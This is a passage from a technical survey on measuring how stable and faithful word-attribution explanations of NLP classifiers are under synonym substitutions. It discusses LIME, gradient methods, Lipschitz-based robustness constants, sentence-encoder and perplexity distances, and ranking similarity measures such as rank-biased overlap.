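A third criterion, which Yin and colleagues call sensitivity, measures the shortest change to the embeddings of the top-ranked words that makes the model switch labels. A shorter change is better. This measure is unrelated to the maximum sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues. If the score is linear in the embeddings and has to fall by 0.30 to change the label, a word whose gradient has length 0.6 needs a change of 0.5, and one whose gradient has length 0.2 needs a change of 1.5. Ranking by gradient length is therefore ideal for a linear model. It also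 does well on SST-2 with BERT, where VaPGD scored 0.542, the vanilla gradient 0.546, LIME 0.626 and random scores 0.853. VaPGD scored best partly because the search for the shortest change uses the same step-by-step procedure that VaPGD uses to score words.

### Why LIME does well when words disappear

LIME and occlusion compute their scores by removing words, so they measure almost exactly what comprehensiveness tests. Ju and colleagues argue that removal tests mostly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test. On SST-2 with BERT, they compared occlusion with Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE, which blanks out the other words. Each method came first on the test most like it. When the test deleted the top words, occlusion scored 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. When the test replaced the top words with likely alternatives,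 Marg came first at 0.391. When it blanked out the unimportant words instead, HEDGE came first at 0.978.

The sign of the scores also matters. The length of a gradient is never negative, so the vanilla gradient can rank a word highly because it lowers the label's probability. In the film line, removing "routine" and a neutral word lowers the probability of a negative label by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20. Removing "routine" and "pleasing" lowers it by only 0.30. A ranking that puts "pleasing" second correctly identifies an influential word but has only half the comprehensiveness.

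The two tests also use different parts of the ranking, since comprehensiveness depends on the top half at most and Spearman correlation covers every word. Yelp reviews in these experiments average 120 words, most of which probably matter little. If LIME ranked the same 12 words first for two texts of this length, in the same order, and shuffled the other 108 at random, the expected correlation would be only 0.27. The shuffling would not affect the drop in the score after removing the top 10%.

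A ranking can be stable but useless, like the constant explanations that score perfectly on the criteria for tables and images. A method that ranks words by their position in the text has a stability of 1, because substitutions do not move any words. In a less extreme case from the BiLSTM results on AG News, the vanilla gradient had a stability of 0.812 but a comprehensiveness of 0.061, compared with 0.062 for random scores.

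Yin and colleagues object to removal tests because deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data, and the score may fall for that reason. This is a fair objection to treating comprehensiveness as the standard of faithfulness. But stability cannot replace comprehensiveness, because it does not measure whether the top-ranked words influence the prediction.

### Same label, same score, same reasoning?

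An example from Sinha and colleagues shows how weak the condition on the label can be. Their search changed "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick" one word at a time. The model's confidence in the negative label fell from 0.98 to 0.97, then 0.86, then 0.57. The label never changed, but by the end the model was close to undecided. With τ = 0.1, only the first replacement would count.

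Limiting the change in score is stricter than requiring the same label when a prediction is confident, but not when it is uncertain. Under τ = 0.1, a score of 0.55 may fall to 0.46, which changes the label in a two-class task, and the definition does not separately require the label to stay the same. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is also within the limit, although it cuts the odds of the label from 99:1 to 9:1. The published search sometimes exceeds the limit. In two of the five BERT examples that Yin and colleagues print, the score changes by 0.12 and 0.15.

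Both conditions assume that if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it reasoned similarly about them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe this assumption as common in the field. The two-part model of Ju and colleagues is a counterexample, because it often selected entirely different words after synonym replacements that left the label unchanged. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low stability score may come from the model or from the explanation method.

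If a substitution moves the model's score for the full text by at most 0.1, any larger change in a word's occlusion score must come partly from a change in the model's score without that word. Occlusion involves no random sampling, so its stability of 0.604 on SST-2 reflects real changes in the model's outputs, although some of the reordering may be among words with nearly equal scores. Gradients are also exact properties of the model. When the vanilla gradient is more stable than occlusion, this means that word rankings by gradient length change less than rankings by the effect of deletion, not that occlusion made more mistakes.

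In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation method. They left the text unchanged, added random noise to the model's output probabilities, and recomputed the explanations from LIME and two sampling versions of SHAP. The rankings stayed the same at every noise level, but noise in the word embeddings changed them considerably. The researchers conclude that the model is probably the main source of the instability.

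The conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. If all of LIME's altered versions of a text receive the same noise, each probability p becomes (p + a)/b, with the same a and b for every version. This multiplies all of LIME's coefficients by 1/b, so their order cannot change as long as b is positive. If each version had received its own noise, the rankings should have changed a great deal, because the noise had a variance of up to 1 and probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The unchanged rankings therefore suggest that the noise was shared, in which case the test could not have detected an unstable method.

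### Noise that looks like instability

The search by Yin and colleagues computes a new explanation for every variant and keeps the one that differs most from the original. If the explanation method relies on random sampling, as LIME does, the search therefore also selects for differences caused by the sampling rather than by the word substitutions.

The random scores in their table show how large this effect can be. Two unrelated rankings have an average correlation of 0, but the search found −0.254 on Yelp. For a text of 120 words, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so −0.254 is almost three standard deviations below zero. Word substitutions cannot affect random scores, so the whole shift comes from choosing the worst of many draws.

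The same would happen to a partly random method. Suppose two LIME runs on the same text have an average correlation of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the substitutions have no effect on the explanations. The lowest correlation among 60 independent runs would then be about 0.27, and this would be the method's stability score under the criterion.

Yin and colleagues chose the number of LIME samples from 100, 200, 500 and 800, all far below LIME's default. Even 800 samples are not many for estimating 120 coefficients, so variation between runs probably contributes to LIME's score of 0.002 on Yelp. Yin and colleagues do not report how much LIME varies on an unchanged text, which Burger and colleagues later measured. A simple control would be to run LIME on the original text as many times as the search runs it on the variants, and compare the lowest score from each set of runs.

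### A similar test with the opposite result

In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also searched for synonym replacements that change an explanation, but required only that the predicted label stay the same. They used 500 correctly classified texts per dataset. For BERT on SST-2 with one word replaced, LIME was the most stable method, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, and the vanilla gradient was the least stable, at 0.48. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 and occlusion 0.64.

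Part of the contradiction comes from the papers using different names for the same method. Yang and colleagues use "vanilla gradient" for the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding, which Yin and colleagues call gradient × input. That method does badly in both papers, and Yang and colleagues did not test the length of the gradient. Multiplying by the embedding lets positive and negative entries cancel out, so a word can have a large gradient and still get a score near zero.

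The results for LIME are harder to reconcile. LIME scored 0.76 with three replacements in the tests of Yang and colleagues, but 0.458 with up to four in those of Yin and colleagues, so the number of replaced words is not the main reason for the difference. The searches also differed. Yang and colleagues chose replacements that changed the rank of as many words as possible or pushed words out of the top five, which is not the same as minimising the Spearman correlation. After one replacement, 80% of the words in LIME's ranking had changed rank, but the correlation was still 0.80 because most had moved only a little.

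Variation between reruns is another possible reason. Yang and colleagues found LIME more stable on long film reviews than on short sentences, while Yin and colleagues found it much less stable on long texts. Too few samples would produce Yin and colleagues' result, but this explanation is a guess because Yang and colleagues do not state how many samples they used.

### Are the replacements really synonyms?

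Some of the published replacements clearly do not preserve the text's meaning. In the examples from Yin and colleagues, "a film well worth seeing" became "a films well worth staring", "general motors" became "comprehensive motors", and a deal worth billions became one worth trillions. The first, a variant for VaPGD, had a correlation of 0.346 and left the model's score unchanged. The replacements that TextExplanationFooler made most often include "cinematographic" for "movie" and "tar" for "oil". In one news report it also replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", so the new text was about a different politician. The correlation fell below 0.2, while the model's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

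Yang and colleagues asked four postgraduates to rate how similar in meaning the variants were to the original sentences, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For the LIME variants of SST-2 sentences, the average was 2.75 with one replaced word and 2.23 with three, not far above the "medium" rating of 2. They consider the meaning unchanged but advise limiting the number of replacements. Yin and colleagues allow four, which is a fifth of an average SST-2 sentence. Ivankay and colleagues later divided the change in the explanation by the distance in meaning between the variant and the original, instead of treating all permitted variants as equally close.

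### Later work on the conflict

These experiments all used BERT and similar models from 2018 and 2019, or older networks. The conflict between stability and removal tests has since appeared in text-generating language models. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes an attribution method called RISE (not the image method of the same name) that avoids splitting importance between redundant parts of a prompt. Its rankings were somewhat less stable under paraphrasing than those of other methods, but removing the parts it ranked highest changed the model's behaviour more. The paper presents this as a deliberate trade-off, because a paraphrase can change which parts of a prompt depend on each other.

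*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) makes the trade explicit by penalising both the error of an explanation and its differences between inputs. Suppose the true occlusion score of "routine" is 0.60 in one version of the film line and 0.40 in another. One can choose two reported scores, a and b, to minimise

(a − 0.60)² + (b − 0.40)² + λ(a − b)²

With λ = 0, the scores stay at 0.60 and 0.40. With λ = 0.5, they become 0.55 and 0.45, which halves the difference between the explanations but makes each wrong by 0.05. A larger λ brings them closer together and increases both errors. This trade-off applies when the model's behaviour has changed. When the differences come from sampling noise, averaging over more samples can improve both stability and accuracy.

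*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that robust explanations should help reveal how a model really reasons. It cites Yin and colleagues as evidence that robustness is effective, but their results support this only in part. VaPGD did better than the vanilla gradient on both stability and comprehensiveness with BERT, but LIME, the least stable of the serious methods on Yelp and AG News, was also the most comprehensive.

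Removal tests do not offer a single alternative standard either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency (the fall in the score when only the top-ranked words remain). For each pair of measures, it constructs two explanations of the same prediction that the measures rank in opposite orders. Four features are enough to produce such a reversal.

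*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) instead replaces words until the label changes, then uses the resulting texts to test explanations. This catches the method that ranks words by their position, because its ranking would stay the same even when the label changed. But a large change in the explanation does not prove faithfulness, since random scores would change just as much.

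## A Lipschitz ratio with distance measured by meaning

Searches over synonyms usually treat every permitted variant as equally close to the original, even when one reads naturally and another is gibberish. In a news story about Intel, the search by Ivankay and colleagues replaced "introduce" with "launch" and "chip" with "specification", among other changes. Their earlier attack, TextExplanationFooler, produced a version in which Intel planned to "insert a dies that summing support". The explanation changed by almost the same amount both times, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28 between the old and new scores. Ivankay and colleagues argue that a robustness measure should distinguish these cases, because an explanation that changes after a barely noticeable edit is less robust than one that changes only after a clumsy edit. They therefore return to the Lipschitz ratio.

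### The constant k

For a text s, their criterion is

k(s) = max d(e(s̃), e(s)) / d_s(s̃, s), over all s̃ near s that have the same predicted label

Here d is the explanation distance and d_s is the input distance. Averaging k(s) over a dataset gives the constant for one explanation method on one model, and a higher constant means less stability. The local Lipschitz estimate has the same form, but it uses Euclidean distances and has no prediction condition.

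The explanation distance is d = (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of word scores. r is 1 if the scores rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one list falls along a straight line as the other rises, so d runs from 0 to 1. Doubling every score leaves r unchanged, which avoids the problem of scale. If an explanation gives every word the same score, r is undefined, so the explanation cannot get a perfect result. But a method that scores words by their position in the text can still get a perfect result of k = 0.

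For the input distance, Ivankay and colleagues use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, its sentence embedding. Training makes the vectors of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. With cos for the cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the distance is

d_s = (1 − cos)/2

They compute k with two encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder and MiniLM.

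In the example of "press the delete key", a complete film review that the classifier labels as negative, the new search chose "hit" and TextExplanationFooler chose "newspaper":

| | "hit" | "newspaper" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | −0.05 | 0.6 |
| Explanation distance | 0.525 | 0.20 |
| Printed similarity | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Input distance | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Ratio from these figures | 26 | 1.0 |
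| Reported k | 30 | 1.1 |

The calculation assumes that the printed similarity is already rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the input distance is 1 minus the similarity. If the printed figures were plain cosines, the ratios would be about 52 and 2, too far from the reported values for rounding to explain. The paper's four other examples also fit this assumption.

By word count, both edits have a distance of 1. With sentence embeddings, the "newspaper" edit is about ten times as far from the original as the "hit" edit, which matches a reader's judgment much better.

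### When the denominator is close to zero

The reported k for "hit" is 27 times the one for "newspaper". The explanation distances differ only by a factor of 2.6, so most of the gap comes from the denominators. Rounding also affects k. A similarity printed as 0.98 may be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, which alone allows k to range from 21 to 35. With a similarity of 0.999, the same change in the explanation would give a k of 525.

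A mild change in the explanation can therefore give a higher k than a complete reversal. A correlation of 0.8 at a similarity of 0.99 gives k = 10, while a correlation of −1 at a similarity of 0.80 gives k = 5. The ratio is meant to behave this way, but it requires the encoder to be accurate to the second or third decimal place. A single text can also distort the average. If 99 texts have k = 2 and one has k = 500, the average is about 7.

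The constant k exaggerates these gaps because both of its distances are squared. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, note that cosine distance, 1 − cos, is not a metric, but the chordal distance is. The chordal distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors rescaled to length 1, and it equals √(2(1 − cos)). The input distance in k is a quarter of its square. So is the explanation distance, because a Pearson correlation is the cosine between two lists after subtracting each list's average. The constant k is therefore the square of an ordinary Lipschitz ratio, and taking square roots turns 30 and 1.1 into 5.5 and 1.0, which reduces the gap from 27-fold to about fivefold.

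Text length also affects the denominator. If an encoder averages one vector per word, replacing one word in a text ten times as long moves the average a tenth as far, and because of the squaring, d_s falls to about a hundredth. The same change in the explanation then gives a k about a hundred times as high, so values of k for short film reviews and long news articles are hard to compare.

Qureshi and colleagues tested such averages on 500 excerpts from two books, with an average length of 46 words. They replaced one word in each excerpt with either a synonym or a random word, so that "good relations", for example, became "right relations" or "than relations". The similarity scores of the averaged vectors barely differed between the two kinds of replacement. Their own measure takes the largest change in any word's vector before the language model processes the context and divides it by the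 largest change afterwards. It separated synonyms from random words much better, but it works only if both texts have the same number of tokens. The averaged vectors came from a GPT-style model, and an encoder trained to compare sentences may do better.

### Perplexity is not a distance

Ivankay and colleagues also compute k with an input distance based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In its standard form, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, define it, perplexity is

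PP(s) = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log pᵢ)

where m is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the language model assigned to token i. If the four words of "press the delete key" had probabilities of 0.01, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.5, the perplexity would be 10, the same as if each word had a probability of 0.1. The input distance is the relative rise in perplexity under the language model GPT-2:

d_s = (PP(s̃) − PP(s)) / (PP(s) + ε)

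The small constant ε keeps this fraction's own denominator above zero, but it does not prevent d_s from being zero or negative. The table shows what happens if the first word changes, the other three probabilities stay fixed, and the explanation distance is 0.525 each time:

| Probability of the new first word | New perplexity | d_s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 31.6 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.0096 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 51 |
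| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.02 | 8.4 | −0.16 | −3.3 |

The most natural replacement, in the last row, is the one a reader is least likely to notice, but its ratio is negative, so the maximum in k would never select it over a variant with a positive ratio. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) recommends the Levenshtein distance for text because it meets every requirement of a metric, including that it is never negative. Levenshtein distance ignores meaning, but so does perplexity, since "Press the enter key" may be as predictable as the original sentence even though it is a different instruction.

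Another problem is that Ivankay and colleagues' perplexity formula multiplies each log probability by the probability itself, so very unlikely words contribute almost nothing. As printed, the formula would give the implausible text in the first row a lower perplexity than the original. This is probably a misprint, since their results make sense with the standard formula.

Even with that formula, perplexity is erratic for short texts. Wang and colleagues measured it with GPT-2 on 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had values between 100 and 1,000, and values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Repeating a passage's last ten tokens lowered the average from 412 to 36. In a related test, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. The film reviews in one of Ivankay and colleagues' datasets had at most 32 tokens,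 well within the unstable range.

The weakness is now well known. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking generated text, reports perplexity only because it is customary. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains language models to handle reworded prompts. It searches for damaging changes to a prompt's embedding but limits how much they can raise the language model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Limiting the change in loss is safer than dividing by it, because a limit still works when the change is zero or negative.

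### Searching with a masked language model

To estimate k, Ivankay and colleagues use an attack called TransformerExplanationAttack. It needs only the classifier's predictions and explanations, and works as follows:

1. Set each word's embedding to zero in turn, and rank the words by how much the explanation changes.
2. Starting from the top of the ranking, hide a few words at a time and let a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, propose 15 candidates for each.
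3. Insert each candidate, and reject it if the label changes.
4. Keep the candidate if the explanation now differs from the original by more than in any earlier version.
5. Stop when the permitted share of words is new.

Hiding several words at once saves time. For a 100-word text with 15 replacements, hiding five words at a time takes three runs of the masked language model instead of 15. This, together with using DistilBERT as that model, made the attack about as fast as TextExplanationFooler.

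A masked language model proposes replacement words that fit the context but are not necessarily synonyms of the originals. In a sports story about Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger, "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers". This sets him against his own team, yet the similarity between the two versions was still 0.97.

The experiments covered five datasets (AG News, two collections of film reviews, Yelp reviews and a set of reliable and unreliable news) and six architectures, from a small convolutional network to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The three attribution methods were gradient saliency, integrated gradients and attention, which uses the weights a network gives to words when it combines them. Two of the architectures have no attention weights, which leaves 16 combinations of architecture and method per dataset. None of the three methods depends on random sampling, so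 k does not include the variation between reruns that would inflate it for LIME.

Ivankay and colleagues varied the limit on replaced words from 1% to 40%, plotted k against the share of words actually replaced, and compared the areas under the curves for the two attacks. For most combinations, the new attack increased the area by 30% to 50% with either sentence encoder, and by 50% to 150% with perplexity. The explanations also changed more on average, so smaller denominators were not the only reason for the gain. But the larger gain with perplexity is partly due to the new attack's design, because its candidates come from a language model that proposes probable words. The results show that the new attack is stronger, but they don't show which explanation method is the most stable.

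The search also does not maximise k, because step 4 compares only changes in the explanation and ignores the input distance. If "crush" changed the explanation by 0.60 at an input distance of 0.15, the search would select it over "hit" and report a k of 4, although it had already tried a variant with a k of 30. Allowing more replacements can lower the reported k, because the input distance grows while the explanation distance cannot exceed 1, whereas a true maximum never falls when the neighbourhood grows. Ivankay and colleagues call their estimate tight, but exceeding an earlier attack's value shows only that their estimate is tighter than that one. Measuring the input distance of every variant and recording the highest ratio would help, without requiring additional explanations.

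### Opposites with similar embeddings

The reliability of the embedding version of k depends on how well the encoder distinguishes synonyms from opposites. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested 60 encoders on 1,000 sentences from Reddit, each with variants that replaced one word or negated the sentence. Most encoders trained on a broad mixture of sentence pairs placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the sentence with a synonym. Most encoders trained on paraphrases were very sensitive to negations and antonyms, probably because their training data included contradictory sentences. Versions of MiniLM appeared in both groups, so interpreting a k computed with MiniLM requires knowing which version was used.

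*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives an example of how serious the errors can be. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a sentence about patients with chest tightness left a cosine similarity of 0.9608, which is a distance of 0.02 in the formula for k. That is the same distance as between "hit" and "press", though the match is a coincidence because the encoders are different. A criterion using the encoder from Frias's example would treat the reversal of a medical instruction as a tiny edit.

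Frias also found that the usual tests make encoders look worse than they are. Similarity scores depend heavily on shared words, and reversing a sentence's meaning often changes only one word, while paraphrasing it changes nearly all of them. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that shared wording distorts embedding similarity. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. For the two best encoders, a random paraphrase scored as more similar to the original than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

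Word substitutions leave most of the text unchanged, so these matched comparisons are the relevant ones. They suggest that a well-chosen encoder would usually place "hit" closer to "press" than it would place an opposite. But a search for the highest ratio tends to select variants whose distance the encoder underestimates. Correcting step 4 of the attack would therefore make this problem worse, because the search would begin to select for the encoder's errors.

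Human ratings can help check whether variants of a text keep its meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied attacks that change a classifier's label by replacing words with synonyms. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. An attack that screened its variants with the Universal Sentence Encoder averaged 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider acceptable. When they raised the required similarity to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the high values of k might disappear under similar screening.

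Better encoders may also help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) significantly improved an encoder's results on negation tests by training it further on synthetic examples. However, Frias found that a deployed similarity check was still unreliable on newly written texts after being switched to the encoder that had done best in the audit.

### Medical text

*DARE* applies the same ratio to medical text, with two main changes. Its sentence encoder is trained on medical sentence pairs, and the replacement words come from masked language models suited to each dataset. For texts with several labels, the whole set of predicted labels must stay the same. The datasets were patients' drug reviews, cancer research abstracts, and hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words from the MIMIC-III database.

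In one review of the antidepressant Zoloft, the search changed "better or happier" to "better or anything". The classifier's confidence stayed at 1.0, but the cosine similarity between the old and new explanations was −0.32. The medical similarity of the texts was 0.99, so the ratio is about 66. For another model, the search changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", and the medical similarity was still 0.93 even though these are different side effects. Medical training does not guarantee a good distance. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports a small test in which every encoder gave negated and antonym pairs a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar.

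*DARE* also tests whether training can lower the ratio. It tries adversarial training, this time on altered texts, and attribution training, which also penalises changes in the explanation. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attribution training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Drug reviews | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
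| Discharge summaries | 2.8 | 2.5 | no result |

Attribution training used integrated gradients and the same kind of search as the test, which may make these figures too favorable. But the training also lowered the ratio for gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and attention. The paper reports an overall reduction of 40% to 60%, while the reductions in its table range from 38% to 76%.

The result for discharge summaries shows how the denominator can create an apparent improvement. The average similarity between the old and new explanations was 0.0 after both ordinary and adversarial training, so the ratio fell from 2.8 to 2.5 only because the search found variants slightly further from the originals. This would be a real gain if the search had looked for the closest damaging variant. But although the text says that the algorithm maximises the ratio, the printed version again compares only changes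 in the explanation.

The published averages also seem to differ from the definition, which averages the ratio over all texts. Of the 32 values in the table, 27 equal, to within rounding, the average explanation distance divided by the average input distance. Dividing averages keeps a few texts with tiny input distances from dominating the result, but also hides the extreme cases that a worst-case criterion is supposed to find.

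## LIME on text and the choice of a similarity measure for ranked words

The attribution methods that Ivankay and colleagues tested with their constant k return the same scores each time they run on the same text. LIME's scores vary between runs because each run draws a new random sample of altered texts. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, prevents this variation. A fixed seed makes the sampling error repeatable, but it does not make the coefficients more accurate.

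If someone replaces a word, reruns LIME and gets a different ranking, either the new word or the new sample may have caused the change. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists small input changes, sampling, repeated runs and the model itself among the causes of unstable LIME explanations, and warns that a user cannot tell which of them caused the instability.

### How much LIME varies on unchanged text

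Burger and colleagues measured this variation for three classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on three datasets. They explained each text with LIME's default of 5,000 samples, explained it again with other sample counts between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared the results:

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
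| Descriptions of symptoms, labelled with a diagnosis | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations therefore differed by 16% to 28.5% on average, even though the texts and models stayed the same. Suppose LIME already loses 28.5 points of similarity on an unchanged film review, and a word substitution lowers the similarity to 65%. The substitution then accounts for only about 6.5 of the 35 points lost.

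This baseline probably overstates the difference between two ordinary runs because it mixes sample counts. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a run with 1,000 samples typically differs from a run with 5,000 by about 1.7 times as much as two runs with 5,000 differ from each other. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to images of documents, avoids this problem by repeating LIME with identical settings and averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs.

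Burger and colleagues use their baseline to criticise the earlier tests by Sinha and colleagues, who ran LIME with only 500 samples. The sampling error is about three times as large at that setting as at the default, so part of the instability in those tests was probably noise. The search used by Sinha and colleagues could also replace the words that LIME had ranked highest, which automatically changes the ranking.

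More samples reduce the noise but require more runs of the classifier, especially for long texts. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, explained predictions about cancer pathology reports. They had used LIME in earlier work and found that stable results on such long reports took a lot of computation. They used gradient × input, which needs no random samples, for the new analysis, which combined about 13,000 explanations.

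### XAIFooler

To test whether word substitutions change LIME's explanations by more than the baseline, Burger and colleagues wrote a search algorithm called XAIFooler. For a text x with explanation e(x), it looks for an altered text x′ that minimises

Sim(e(x), e(x′))

under four constraints:

- The model predicts the same label for x and x′.
- The similarity in meaning between x and x′ is at least δ.
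- The number of replaced words is at most a share ε of the words in x.
- The k words that LIME ranked highest for x all still appear in the explanation of x′.

The last constraint addresses the objection to replacing top-ranked words. The limit on replacements is less clear, because the main text sets ε to 10%, with at least three words allowed, while the appendix gives 20%.

The search works as follows:

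1. Set aside the k top-ranked words and common words such as "the".
2. Sort the remaining words by how much the prediction changes when each one is missing.
3. For each word in turn, try replacements that are close to it in an embedding space and have the same part of speech.
4. Keep the replacement that makes the explanation least similar to the original, provided that it meets the constraints.
5. Stop at the limit on replaced words.

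In one description of a skin rash, XAIFooler changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from the phrase "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

The next table gives the share of the top-ranked words that stayed at the top, first without any change to the text and then after XAIFooler's substitutions:

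| Dataset | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, top 5 words | 0.83, then 0.75 | 0.83, then 0.72 | 0.82, then 0.72 |
| Symptoms, top 3 | 0.88, then 0.73 | 0.85, then 0.74 | 0.76, then 0.67 |
| Gender bias, top 2 | 0.89, then 0.71 | 0.87, then 0.71 | 0.93, then 0.78 |

For DistilBERT on IMDB, an average of 1.25 of the top five words dropped out after the substitutions, but 0.85 dropped out even without substitutions. LIME's own variation therefore accounted for about two thirds of the apparent effect. For the same model on the gender-bias texts, it accounted for 38%.

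Simple subtraction is still only a rough correction. Like the search by Yin and colleagues, XAIFooler keeps the least similar of many explanations, so it also selects for explanations that differ by chance because of LIME's random sampling. The substitutions therefore account for less of the difference than subtraction suggests.

The baseline may also overstate LIME's instability. Burger and colleagues ran a version of their search that tried to move the explanation's centre of mass. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, more top words stayed in place after this search than when the text was unchanged (0.89 against 0.83 for DistilBERT on IMDB). Replacing words cannot make LIME's sampling more accurate, so the baseline probably contains extra variation, perhaps from the mixed sample counts.

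XAIFooler was usually more damaging than random substitutions or a search guided by the straight-line distance between scores. All three methods replaced words under comparable limits, so the choice of similarity measure seems to affect the search a great deal.

### What a similarity measure should do

Burger and colleagues set four demands on a measure for comparing two LIME explanations:

- Position should matter. A fall from first place to tenth should count for more than a fall from tenth to twentieth.
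- The size of the scores should matter, not only their order.
- The measure should work when the lists contain different words, because every substitution removes one word and adds another.
- It should work when the lists have different lengths, which happens if a replacement already occurs elsewhere in the text.

The requirement that a similarity measure account for position comes from research on search engines. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii argue that a change near the top of a results page should increase the distance between two rankings more than a change near the bottom, and that moving a highly relevant document should increase it more than moving an irrelevant one.

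Many simple measures fail at least one demand. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It ignores order completely. Spearman's footrule, which is not the same as the Spearman correlation, adds up how many places each word has moved:

F(A, B) = Σ |i − j|

Here i and j are a word's places in the two lists. For n shared words, the largest possible sum is n²/2, rounded down. Dividing the sum by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity. A word missing from one list has no place there, and a common solution is to add n/2 to the sum for it. The footrule gives a move at the bottom of the list the same weight as an equal move at the top.

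Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed for comparing the results of search engines. RBO looks at the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and averages the overlap with shrinking weights:

RBO(A, B) = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · X_d/d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

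X_d is the number of words that appear in the top d places of both lists, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the top places. A match in first place is worth 69% of the total score at p = 0.5, 52% at p = 0.7 and 26% at p = 0.9.

Burger and colleagues say RBO meets all four demands, but RBO does not use LIME's scores. If the top two words swap places, RBO falls by the same amount whether their scores were 1.77 and 0.59 or 0.60 and 0.59, even though another run of LIME could easily swap them in the second case. RBO's weights come from p alone, so it meets the demand about the size of the scores only loosely.

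Words with equal scores cause a related problem, because RBO compares ordered lists and LIME may give many words a score of zero. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that sorting tied search results by document number inflates RBO, since the tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. Sorting zero-score words by their position in the text would have the same effect. Corsi and Urbano propose versions of RBO that account for ties.

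### One example, several similarities

Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example from the symptom data. The patient writes of feeling "really sick", having a rash all over the body and being "worried". The search changed "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". These are LIME's explanations:

| Place | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
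| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The lists share four words and contain ten distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 4/10 = 0.40. For the footrule, the shared words move 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 places, and each of the three missing words adds 3.5. The total is 15.5 out of a maximum of 24, so the similarity is 1 − 15.5/24 = 0.35.

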